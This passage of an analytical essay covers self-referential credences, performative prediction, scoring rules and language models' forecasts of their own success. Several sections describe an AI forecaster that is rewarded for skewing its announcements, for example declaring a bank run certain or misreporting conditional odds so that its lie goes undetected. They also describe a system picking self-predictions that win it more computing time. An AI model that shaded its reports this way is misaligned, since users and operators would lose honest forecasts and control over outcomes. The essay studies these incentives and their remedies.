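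The result is less strange than it looks, because "not π" is equivalent to "π has probability at least 1/2", which is true of this reasoner. Being certain of "not π" satisfies the introspection principle in this case but makes the reasoner's probabilities incoherent.

### Where Caie's rule leads

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's rule because of what it requires for other sentences. One such sentence is true if and only if its own probability is at most 1/2, so it differs from π only when that probability is exactly 1/2. The most accurate credence by the rule is 1/2, which makes the sentence true. The reasoner's credence is then at most 1/2, but the reasoner is only 50% confident of this. The rule therefore conflicts with introspection too, so a designer who gave up coherence to keep introspection would lose both.

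The rule can also require negative credences. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own probability lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. A credence of −1/4 makes the sentence false and has a squared error of 1/16, while every credence from 0 to 1 has a squared error of at least 1/4. A designer could forbid negative credences, but the accuracy argument was supposed to explain why credences should behave like probabilities, and here it supports one that does not.

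A failure that Fallenstein pointed out to Campbell-Moore is harder to patch. Suppose the reasoner has credences in π and in a trivially equivalent sentence, such as "π or π". A credence of 1/2 in π makes both sentences false, so the most accurate credence in the second is 0. A system that followed the rule would give the two equivalent sentences different credences, because only its credence in π affects whether they are true.

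The recommended credences depend on how one measures accuracy. Campbell-Moore's example is a sentence that is true exactly when either its own probability is at most 0.5, or its own probability is at most 0.6 and its negation's is at least 0.2. The two best candidates are 0.5 for the sentence with 0 for its negation, and 0.6 with 0.2. Both make the sentence true. The squared errors add up to 0.25 for the first pair and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 for the second, so the second is more accurate by that measure. The absolute errors add up to 0.5 and 0.6, which makes the first more accurate. The first is also more accurate by the logarithmic score, which adds up minus the logarithm of the credence given to the truth about the sentence and about its negation, and comes to 0.69 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second.

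Squared error and the logarithmic score both favour coherent credences for ordinary sentences, so a designer can use either, but the designer would have to defend a particular measure for self-referential sentences. Campbell-Moore also proves that, in a rich enough language, almost nothing about the required credences is fixed in advance. For any credences close enough to one of the two possible assignments of truth values, there is some sentence for which the rule requires them.

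### Fitting beliefs to the world

Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, whom Campbell-Moore follows here, think Caie's rule gets the direction of fit wrong. Credences should fit the world, but the rule rewards a reasoner for credences that make the world easier to describe.

This could matter in ordinary forecasting. Suppose a system announces the chance that a delivery will be late, and a higher figure makes the staff more careful, so that announcing p makes the chance 0.6 − p, or 0 if p is above 0.6. The only accurate announcement is 0.3, and its expected squared error is 0.21. If the system announces 0.37, the chance falls to 0.23 and the expected error falls to about 0.197. A developer who trained the system to minimise squared error would therefore be training it to announce 0.37, even if it could work out that the true chance would be 0.23. The expected error falls because a less likely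 delay is easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than overstating the chance increases it.

Caie asks how accurate some credences would be if a reasoner adopted them. Campbell-Moore distinguishes this from how accurate those credences look to a reasoner that has not adopted them. There are two ways to answer the second question. Suppose a reasoner currently gives credence 1/3 to π and 2/3 to "not π".

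- It could average the possible errors, using its current credences as weights. By this method its current credences look best, as any coherent credences do.
- It could use its current credences to work out the facts. Since it gives π less than 1/2, π is true, and the most accurate credences are 1 in π and 0 in "not π".

The first method is the usual one, but it is too lenient for a self-model because it never compares an agent's beliefs about her credences with the credences themselves. Campbell-Moore imagines Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and certain that she is certain it landed heads. Her credences are coherent, so they look best by their own standards, even though she is completely wrong about her own mind.

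She therefore prefers the second method. She proves that, for standard measures of accuracy, its corrections are the same as the steps of the revision theory over worlds. These steps never settle on a credence in π, because no credence in π looks best to a reasoner that has it.

An interval can do better. She scores its lower end as if open sentences were false and its upper end as if they were true. Scored this way, the assignments that look best by their own standards are exactly the fixed points of her Kripke-style construction, at least for finite, self-contained lists of sentences, so the interval from 0 to 1 for π needs no correction. She suggests a similar result for sets of probability functions. Judged by the function that gives π probability 0, the best function is the one that gives it 1, and vice versa, so the set containing both looks best by its own standards. This part of the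 argument is incomplete because she has not settled how to compare the accuracy of two sets.

The standard that accepts an interval from 0 to 1 for π would reject it for a fair coin, where both ends would move to 1/2. So the interval is not stable for π merely because it is uninformative. The standard leaves an interval wide only where nothing would justify narrowing it. This is the best argument that an unsettled value for π correctly describes the reasoner's state, though whether the reasoner can act on that value is a separate question.

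### Not betting at one's own credences

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone considers fair but that is sure to lose them money. Only incoherent credences allow one on ordinary sentences, but any credence in π does. Suppose a reasoner trades tickets that pay $1 if π is true, at a price equal to its credence. If its credence is 0.6, π is false, and it loses 60 cents on each ticket it buys. If its credence is 0.4, π is true, and it loses 60 cents on each ticket it sells, because it receives 40 cents and must pay $1. The loss is smallest, at 50 cents, when its credence is exactly 1/2.

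Caie suggested that a reasoner in this position should minimise its loss. Campbell-Moore shows that minimising the average loss on one-dollar bets is the same as following Caie's accuracy rule with absolute error. Minimising this loss therefore leads to the same oddities, and it can conflict with the squared-error version of the rule, as in the choice between 0.5 with 0 and 0.6 with 0.2.

She proposes that the reasoner should stop betting at its credences. If it gives π a credence of 0.3 and knows this, it can work out that π is true, so it should be willing to pay up to $1 for a ticket. It avoids a sure loss because the facts depend on its credence and it no longer uses that credence as a price. Philosophers already accept that credences and betting prices can differ in other cases, such as when the bookmaker knows more than the bettor.

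For a ticket on "the coin lands heads or π", with a fair coin, she tentatively suggests a price of $1 if the reasoner's credence in π is below 1/2. Otherwise she suggests 50 cents, because π is then false and the ticket pays only if the coin lands heads. She leaves the general rule to future work.

An obvious drawback of the proposal is that a reasoner that will pay $1 for a ticket on π seems to believe π, whatever number it has stored as its credence. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* also separates credences from betting odds, but defines credences as weights that we deliberately use as inputs to decisions. In Campbell-Moore's proposal, the credence in π is no longer such a weight, because the reasoner uses it only as a fact from which to predict something else. She accepts this because she does not think betting behaviour defines credence, and she suggests that the reasoner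 should perhaps be content to let its credence and its odds differ. If it changed its credence to match its odds, it would have to change its odds again.

A program can easily store two numbers, one to describe its state and one to guide its decisions. This works as long as other people respond only to the first. If Alice's boss starts to watch her bets instead of her manner, the second number has the same problem as the first. Campbell-Moore notes that there is a version of π about betting odds, which is true if and only if the reasoner's fair odds for it are below 1/2.

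### Believing that one is an anti-expert

An anti-expert is worse than an unreliable judge because an anti-expert tends to be wrong in a way that an observer could exploit by believing the opposite. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) argue that one should never believe oneself to be an anti-expert. They give the example of someone whose every considered judgement about which way to turn is wrong. If he decides to go left, he should have gone right. Reversing the decision does not help, because "right" is then his considered judgement and is wrong too.

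A short calculation supports their advice. Suppose a coherent reasoner knows that its credence in a claim is 0.8. It is on the wrong side only if the claim is false, which it gives a credence of 0.2. If its credence in the claim is 0.3, it is on the wrong side only if the claim is true, which it gives a credence of 0.3. So it can never be more than 50% confident that it is on the wrong side.

The advice amounts to telling Alice not to believe what she has heard about her boss. But arithmetic proves that any single credence in π is on the wrong side, so a reasoner can follow the advice for π only if it gives up having a single credence in π.

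Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, denies that the advice holds for real people, who can sometimes become more rational by accepting that they are anti-experts. This is compatible with the calculation, which assumes coherence and perfect knowledge of one's own credences. Developers can also correct a machine from outside. If tests show that a navigation system picks the wrong turning 90% of the time, they can add a separate program that reverses its choice. The navigation system never has to believe that it is an anti-expert, and the combined system is right 90% of the time as long as nothing in the world responds to its answer.

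### Suspending judgement

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a reasoner should suspend judgement about π, neither believing nor disbelieving it. Bowen represents suspension by a set of credence functions. A credence of 1/2 would not express it, since someone who assigns 1/2 to a fair coin landing heads has a definite opinion about its chances. Campbell-Moore gave similar advice in her talk *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios* (2018), for situations in which any opinion one adopts makes one want to change it.

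On one reading of these sets, each function is an acceptable way of making a vague attitude precise. Bowen prefers to treat the whole set as a definite attitude with gaps. She takes comparisons such as "A is at least as likely as B" to be more basic than numerical credences. On her account, someone who suspends judgement about π may consider neither π at least as likely as heads nor heads at least as likely as π. This suits a machine, because a program can record a state in which some comparisons are missing.

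But if suspension is a definite state, a sentence can refer to it. Bowen calls this the revenge problem, after a similar problem for solutions to the liar paradox. Someone who suspends judgement can face a new sentence about the contents of their own set of credences, and suspending judgement does not resolve it. The semantics face the same kind of difficulty with sentences about the lower ends of intervals. Bowen responds that the reasoner's attitude to the new sentence should be indeterminate, which she represents by a set of sets. A further sentence can refer to that indeterminacy, and she gives the same response at each level.

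*Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) applies a supervaluational account of truth to rational credences and also finds that indeterminate states can be stable, meaning that they do not undermine themselves. *Belief and rational indeterminacy* (2021) places the indeterminacy in rationality itself, so that when a belief is about its own absence, there may be no fact about which state rationality permits. That could be true, but it gives a programmer nothing to implement, because the program will still be in some state.

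### Whether there may be no rational answer

Another possibility is that every option is irrational, which Reaber's *Rational Feedback* calls a theoretical dilemma. Reaber imagines a mind reader who observes your credence in a claim and then sets the claim's chance by a rule you know. If you know your credence and know that the mind reader is observing it now, your credence has to be a fixed point of the rule, as an accurate public forecast does.

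In Hilary Greaves's original version of Alice's story, the chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is Alice's credence that she will be promoted. The fixed point is 1/2, so a credence of 1/2 is stable and accurate. The threshold version has no fixed point, so it may be a dilemma.

Reaber finds it intuitively obvious that there are no theoretical dilemmas, but thinks every argument that they are strictly impossible fails. There are better arguments that they arise only for highly idealised reasoners. A person rarely knows their exact credence, and if Alice is unsure whether hers is above or below 1/2, she can be unsure about the promotion too. These arguments are less reassuring for machines, because a program that can read its stored probability and its clock is much closer to Reaber's idealised reasoner than any person is.

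Difficulties can remain even when the response is smooth. Suppose the mind reader observes your credence twice and sets the chance equal to the difference between the readings. If you plan to keep the same credence throughout, only a credence of 0 is accurate. But after a first reading of 0, the chance will equal your second credence, whatever it is. Accuracy then gives you no reason to stay at 0, and if you could foresee moving to 0.4, your first credence was wrong. Reaber suggests that smooth rules of this kind could produce a dilemma even though they have fixed points. A designer whose system publishes several forecasts of the same event should therefore check them together.

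Schechter's paradox about rational credence leads to a similar choice. One response Schechter lists is that some sentences have no rational credence. But these sentences seem meaningful, so anyone who gives this response would have to explain why no attitude to them is right.

A designer does not have to decide whether dilemmas exist, because even if every option is irrational in the philosopher's sense, some will lose less money or cause less damage than others. Bowen (2023) defends a more permissive position, modest pluralism, which limits the attitudes one may take but does not always require one particular attitude to a claim that one is certain is indeterminate. On either view, the designer can use practical considerations to choose which output a machine should produce.

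### A machine that has to quote odds

Suppose a machine is in Alice's position. Its operator will upgrade it if and only if the machine quotes a price below 50 cents for an upgrade ticket. The ticket pays $1 if the upgrade happens, and anyone can buy or sell one at the quoted price.

With a single price, the machine loses at least 50 cents on each ticket, by the same argument as for π. If it keeps correcting its price using the latest facts, the price swings between $0 and $1 and the machine loses more, because traders buy tickets worth $1 from it when the price is $0 and sell it worthless tickets when the price is $1.

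The interval from 0 to 1 can be read as two prices, with the machine buying at $0 and selling at $1. It then cannot lose, whichever price the operator looks at. But few traders will accept these terms, so the machine fails if its purpose is to provide a market.

A set of probability functions leads to the same prices as the Kripke-style semantics for this ticket, but not for every combination of tickets. Suppose someone offers the machine two tickets together for 90 cents, one that pays $1 if the upgrade happens and one that pays $1 if it does not. Every function in the set values the pair at $1, so the machine can buy it and make a sure profit of 10 cents. Under the Kripke-style semantics, "it happens or it does not" also has the interval from 0 to 1, so a machine that used the lower end as its buying price would refuse the offer.

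Randomising lets the machine trade at a single price, if it controls the order of events. It could take orders at 50 cents, then toss a fair coin and show the operator a price of 49 or 51 cents. The upgrade happens half the time, so the machine breaks even on average. If traders could see the result of the toss before ordering, they would win every time.

The machine could also refuse to quote a price. The outcome then depends on how the operator's program is written. "Upgrade if the price is below 50 cents" and "upgrade unless the price is at least 50 cents" are equivalent whenever there is a price. If there is none, the first program does not upgrade the machine and the second does. A machine that knows which program the operator uses can therefore infer the outcome from its own refusal, which is a practical form of Bowen's revenge problem.

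The choice of output also affects the machine's own decisions. Suppose it can order extra memory, gaining 10 units if the upgrade happens and losing 6 if it does not. A machine that always quotes 50 cents, and treats this as a probability of 1/2, expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 units. It orders the memory, the upgrade never happens, and it loses 6 every time. A machine that tosses the coin also has a probability of 1/2, but it actually gains 2 on average. If it sees the coin before ordering, it can order only when the upgrade is coming, and gains 5 on average. A machine that uses the interval from 0 to 1 and chooses the option with the best worst case orders nothing and gains nothing.

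The table compares the five outputs, for a case like π, on the four tests of a usable self-model.

| Output | Definite? | Computable, with known error? | Survives being known? | Decision rule it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval from 0 to 1 | Yes, with a rule for intervals | Yes for finite lists of sentences; otherwise only bounds, which may stay wide | Yes, unless the outcome depends on the interval | Choose the action with the best worst case |
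| Set of functions, {0, 1} | Yes, with a rule for sets | Yes for finite lists | Yes, unless the outcome depends on the set | Take an action that every function favours; if there is none, use the best worst case |
| Swing between 0 and 1 | No, since it depends on the moment | Yes for finite lists, one step at a time | No | Average over a whole cycle, and never act on the latest value alone |
| 1/2 with randomising | Yes | Yes for one forecast; possibly very slow for many | Yes, until someone sees the draw | Maximise expected value, and make others commit before the draw |
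| Suspension | Only if it triggers a set action | Only where the program can establish that no number is accurate | Yes, unless the outcome depends on suspension | Use a fallback, such as passing the decision to a person |

Randomising does best on these tests when the machine can hide the draw and either outcome is acceptable. It is a poor choice when one outcome is dangerous, because chance would then decide whether that outcome occurs. For a system that is allowed to act unsupervised only when it is confident of success, a wide interval or suspension is safer, provided its designer has specified that it must wait for a person when it has no settled number.

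## How to choose among several consistent self-predictions

The yoga student has more than one accurate forecast of her handstand, whereas Alice has none of her promotion. In Campbell-Moore's version, where the threshold is 1/2, the accurate forecasts are 0 and 1. In Carr's version, where the student's chance of success equals her confidence, every number from 0 to 1 is accurate. Tal and Silva's *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact* discusses cases like these, in which people seem to have no reason to hold one belief over another. The cases are awkward for evidentialism, the view that we should believe all and only what fits our evidence, because each of several beliefs would fit the student's evidence once she held it.

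### A curve with three fixed points

A real student's chances probably rise smoothly with her confidence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a curve that suits her, although their own example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability p, the chance of a run becomes

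f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Let p be the student's confidence and f(p) her chance of success. The last term is 0 when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the three fixed points.

The curve's slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so each revision shrinks a small error and the value returns to the fixed point. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so each revision makes a small error about 22% larger. If the student starts at 0.5 and keeps replacing her confidence with the chance the curve gives for it, her confidence falls to about 0.12 after ten revisions. If she starts at 0.7, it rises to about 0.88.

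Smaller steps worked for the forecaster whose revisions overshot, but they can't make 0.6 stable. They only slow the drift, because each correction still moves the prediction away from 0.6. A program can still find 0.6 by repeatedly halving an interval or by moving in the opposite direction to each correction, but it would have to keep doing so to stay there.

A semantics that requires only a fixed point allows all three values. Kripke's least fixed point avoids the choice by assigning the truth-teller the whole interval from 0 to 1. A similar process for the smooth curve would start with that interval and revise both ends. The lower end would rise from 0 to 0.081 and eventually to 0.1, and the upper end would fall from 1 to 0.946 and eventually to 0.9. The final interval contains every consistent answer, so it doesn't determine which one to choose.

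Declining to choose a self-prediction can still have consequences. In the threshold version, a student who does not choose one has not reached a confidence of 1/2, so she presumably fails.

### Agents that leave the button to each other

Reflective oracles return a single answer where several are consistent, but their definition doesn't guarantee a good one. The procrastination paradox shows how bad the answer can be. An endless series of agents take turns deciding whether to press a button, which must be pressed once, no matter when. Each agent presses it unless it is sure that a later agent will.

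To state this with an oracle, let Bᵢ be a program that outputs 1 with the probability that agent i presses or Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1. The oracle lets Bᵢ do this without running all the later programs. Agent i sends the oracle the query (Bᵢ₊₁, 1) and presses if the answer is 0. If Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability below 1, the oracle must answer 0, so the agent presses. If the probability is exactly 1, the oracle may give either answer.

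Write bᵢ for the probability that Bᵢ outputs 1. The paradox then takes three steps:

1. Suppose some bᵢ is below 1. Bᵢ outputs 1 at least as often as Bᵢ₊₁ does, so bᵢ₊₁ is below 1 too.
2. Agent i therefore presses for certain, which makes bᵢ equal to 1 and contradicts the assumption. So every bᵢ is 1, and every agent is sure that a later one will press.
3. The oracle may now answer 1 to every query, in which case nobody presses. Each Bᵢ still outputs 1 with certainty, because Bᵢ₊₁ does.

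Under another, equally consistent oracle, the first agent presses. The agents with the bad oracle never see evidence against their belief, because at any time only finitely many of them have had a turn. Their beliefs again violate countable additivity, because they give probability 0 to a press within the next n turns, for every n, but probability 1 to a press eventually.

One reply is that the paradox needs an infinite future. If there are only a hundred agents, the last one knows that nobody comes after it, so it presses if no one else has. An uncertain end also avoids the paradox. If the series has a 1% chance of stopping after each turn, no agent can be more than 99% sure of a later press, and the first agent presses.

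Discounting also helps. Suppose a press is worth 1 now and 10% less for each turn of delay. A promise that agents have deferred n times is then worth at most 0.9ⁿ, so a promise they defer forever is worth nothing. Without discounting, the value of waiting only has to stay the same from one turn to the next, so any constant value is consistent. However, discounting also makes a sufficiently distant disaster hardly matter, which some designers will not accept.

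Those who take the paradox seriously reply that people see at once that the only safe course is to press now, even in the infinite case. They conclude that a theory that permits waiting misses part of how people reason. This criticism of the theory seems right, but a deadline is an easy remedy for a system that hands unfinished work to its successors.

### Agents that consult the same oracle

The agents in the button example share one oracle, so at least their beliefs agree. Agents with different oracles may have conflicting beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" for players' beliefs about each other. This selection matters a lot in games with several equilibria.

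Suppose two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. One car's oracle selects the left equilibrium and the other's selects the right. Each oracle is accurate about programs that consult it, but the oncoming car consults a different oracle, so both cars predict wrongly and collide.

A shared oracle is hard to justify as an assumption when different developers build the players. Rationality alone does not determine which oracle they should use, just as it does not determine which side of the road drivers should use. The players need a convention, or time to learn each other's habits.

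The assumption is much more reasonable for an agent modelling itself. Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, can use one oracle both to predict and to act, so it doesn't need to coordinate with another agent. But if a developer replaces the oracle and the new version selects a different fixed point, the old version's predictions about its successor's behaviour may be wrong, even though both versions are consistent.

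### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers study forecasts that change what they forecast under the name performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). In one of their examples, a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They define two standards for a predictive model:

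- A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using this one.
- A model is optimal if it does at least as well on the data it produces as any other model would on the data that other model produces.

Their main example is a biased coin, and a simplified version shows how the stable forecast differs from the optimal one. Suppose that announcing p makes the chance of heads 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast is 0.75, which makes the chance 0.75, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 0.833, which makes the chance only 0.767, but its expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183. Exaggerating therefore reduces the expected error, as it did with the forecast of late deliveries.

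Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a model announces a single probability, that prediction is stable if and only if it is a fixed point. Developers often reach such points without looking for them, because they train a model, deploy it, and retrain it on the resulting data, which amounts to repeated revision. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the model's influence on the data is weak enough, retraining converges to a stable model that is close to an optimal one.

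With the three-point curve, the influence is too strong for that guarantee to hold. Retraining converges from almost any starting point, but the starting point determines the result. A newspaper that first announced 0.5 would end up at 0.1, and one that first announced 0.7 would end up at 0.9. The first model in effect determines whether the bank is likely to survive, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

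### What scoring rules reward

A proper scoring rule is a way of marking forecasts under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Squared error is one example. The guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the outcome, and the bank-run curve shows what can happen when it does:

| Announced probability | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error | Squared gap between the two |
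|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0.003 |

Announcing a probability of 1 gives the lowest expected error of any announcement. An AI that only minimized this error would therefore announce that a run was certain, which would make one about 95% likely, even though it could have given an honest forecast of 0.1.

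Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, there is a response curve with a single fixed point where some other report scores better than the fixed point. They also show that for a smooth curve drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

With squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting chance is at most the curve's steepest slope multiplied by the report's distance from 1/2. In the coin example, this bound is 0.2 × 0.333, or about 0.067, which equals the actual gap between the report of 0.833 and the chance of 0.767. The incentive to misreport is therefore small when the forecast has little influence on the outcome.

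For two outcomes, a designer can make the gap as small as desired by choosing a different scoring rule. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. In their example, an expert earns millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

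Even a rule that ensured honest forecasts would not be neutral between fixed points. A proper scoring rule gives higher expected scores to honest forecasts of more predictable events, so it never prefers a fixed point that lies between two others. On the bank-run curve, it would reject 0.6 and favour 0.1 or 0.9, depending on its formula. Those two score equally under squared error, so a trivial change to the formula could determine which is chosen, and therefore whether a bank run is likely.

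Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest training a system to match the outcomes that its last forecast produced, without rewarding it for changing them. Such a system has no incentive to steer towards predictable outcomes, but it can still settle at a bad fixed point, depending on where it starts.

### Honest forecasts that leave the choice open

Work since 2024 has found better ways to get forecasters to report honestly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes asking for conditional forecasts. If a forecast of many Covid cases leads a government to impose social distancing, the distancing may make the forecast wrong. The forecaster can instead predict the number of cases with distancing and the number without. These two predictions stay correct whatever the government does, as long as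 the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

For the yoga student, the conditional forecasts make up the curve that gives her chance of success at each level of confidence. The forecast that she succeeds nine times out of ten at a confidence of 0.9 is true whether or not she is that confident. With a self-model of this kind, the designer can compare all three fixed points.

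Conditional forecasts create another incentive to lie, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified in 2010. Suppose one action gives a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. An honest forecaster leads the user to take the first, and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster claims the first action's probability is only 0.2, the user takes the second and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the user never tries the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general.

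*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the incentive by making two forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the other's, and the user believes the more optimistic forecast for each action. If both tell the lie, each expects a score of zero. If one honestly reports 0.5 instead, the user takes the first action, and the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.25 against the liar's 0.34, so it wins by 0.09. Hudson assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the action they would prefer if they knew the facts. In small experiments, training on this objective also removed manipulative behavior that models had already learned.

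Another remedy from Boeken and colleagues is to score only the squared gap between the forecast and the resulting chance, estimated from several outcomes of the same forecast. Expected squared error also includes the outcome's own unpredictability, and only that part rewards steering. In the table, announcing 1 loses its advantage under this score. But 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all score a perfect 0, so it no longer gives any reason to prefer one fixed point to another.

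Calibration leaves the choice open too. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on for other numbers. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a program can always find approximately calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people react to them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that such reactions made accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. Perdomo's program runs a forecasting method whose errors would average out even against an adversary, then picks at random among the rules the method has used.

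Perdomo also proves that perfectly calibrated forecasts can have the largest expected error of any available forecasts. Carr's yoga student is a simple case. If she is always 50% confident, she succeeds half the time and is perfectly calibrated. But her expected squared error is 0.25, the highest she could have at any level of confidence, while at 0% or 100% confidence it would be 0.

Stronger guarantees fail in the very cases where there are several consistent self-predictions to choose among. A smooth curve with two fixed points must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere between them, since it rises by as much as p does. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that retraining converges when a similar measure of influence is below 1, but that when it is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model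 can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. This is a worst-case result for models with many parameters, but finding the best stable model is at least as hard as finding any stable model.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies forecasters who announce a set of outcomes that should contain the true one, say, 90% of the time. It finds that the difficulty depends on L, the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome. When L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², so a forecaster at L = 0.9 needs about a hundred times as much data as one whose forecast has no influence. When L is 1 or above, no procedure guarantees sets that are both reliable and small enough to be useful.

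### Who should choose, and by what standard

When several forecasts are consistent and accurate, the obvious standard is to choose the one that leads to the best results. Antill (2016) defends this standard for people, arguing that when a belief is self-fulfilling, we ought to believe whatever would be best if true. On his account, the goodness of an outcome can be a genuine reason to believe it will happen, though this looks like wishful thinking. By this standard, the student should be 90% confident.

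The advice depends on knowing the curve. If a student has always had a confidence of 0.1, she cannot learn from her record that 0.9 is available. A developer could test for this in a system by setting its confidence to 0.7 in a simulation. On the three-point curve, it would then succeed about 72% of the time instead of 10%, so a few dozen trials would be enough to find out.

The fixed point with the best results might also be unstable. If that point were 0.6, a system would have to correct itself constantly to stay there, and a small error could send it to 0.1 or 0.9. A designer might reasonably accept slightly worse results for a prediction that the system returns to after small errors.

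The student's confidence mainly affects her, but a bank-run forecast affects thousands of depositors, so choosing one is closer to setting policy than to making a prediction. An accurate forecast can still do harm, which is the subject of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023). If a hospital withholds treatment from patients because a model predicts they are unlikely to survive, their deaths will make the model look right.

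Boeken and colleagues deal with this by rewarding the forecaster mainly for good outcomes for the user and slightly for accuracy. This requires someone to specify what the user wants, which Hudson considers notoriously difficult for AI systems. His competing forecasters do not need this information, because the user compares their predictions and chooses. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for equilibria and calls for continuous involvement by institutions. Searching for equilibria and involving institutions can work together, since someone has to know which outcomes are possible before an institution can choose among them.

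A machine's forecasts of its own success call for the same division of labour. Suppose an operator gives a system more computing time when it reports more confidence, and the extra time makes success more likely. A low forecast and a high forecast can then both be fixed points. If the system chooses between them, it also chooses how much computing time it gets. It would be safer for the system to report how its chance of success varies with its stated confidence, and let the operator decide.

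The operator may also be able to change the curve. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an honest forecaster only where there is a single, desirable fixed point, and a small intervention can sometimes create that situation. If a deposit guarantee lowered the chance of a bank run by three percentage points at every forecast, the fixed points at 0.6 and 0.9 would disappear, leaving only one at about 0.06, which retraining would reach from any starting point.

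## How well trained AI systems predict themselves

Christiano's argument assumes that a system that estimates other quantities well will also make good estimates about itself. Researchers can now test this assumption on trained language models. Most of their experiments test whether a model can estimate its own chance of success, predict its own behaviour better than an outsider could, or report its own internal states.

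### Chances of success

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that models could learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly, though their probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of task.

More recent experiments use harder tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software problems drawn at random from a difficult benchmark. One copy of a model tried to fix each problem, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had a newer model list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, and the model attempted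 the rest.

The last column of the table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Forecast | Average forecast | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software fixes, after the attempt | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software fixes, after the attempt | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
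| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software fixes, after the attempt | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures, before the attempt | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

All three software models ranked the tasks slightly better before the attempt than after seeing the finished code, though these differences could be due to chance.

The mathematical model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 conjectures, but it settled 9. Forecasting 50% for every conjecture would have given a smaller squared error. But the forecasts helped rank the problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% (24%), compared with 7% of the others.

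A model that can settle open conjectures overestimated its own success rate sixfold, which casts some doubt on Christiano's assumption. Part of the overestimate may come from how the model chose the problems. Even if a forecaster's errors average out over all problems, it will be too optimistic about the ones it picks because their forecasts are high. Q-learning overestimates the value of the action that looks best for a similar reason. This selection effect can't explain the software results, because Kaddour and colleagues chose those tasks at random.

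Some models make better decisions after experiencing failure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Half the tasks were within the model's ability, and the model saw the result of every contract it accepted. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and made a profit, mainly because it became more cautious rather than better at telling which tasks it could do. The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities, so these probabilities can affect what a model does even when they are wrong.

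Average overconfidence is easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts and its success rates from 0.42 to 0.01 by fitting a standard formula to its forecasts and results. But the formula leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so they distinguish successes from failures no better than before.

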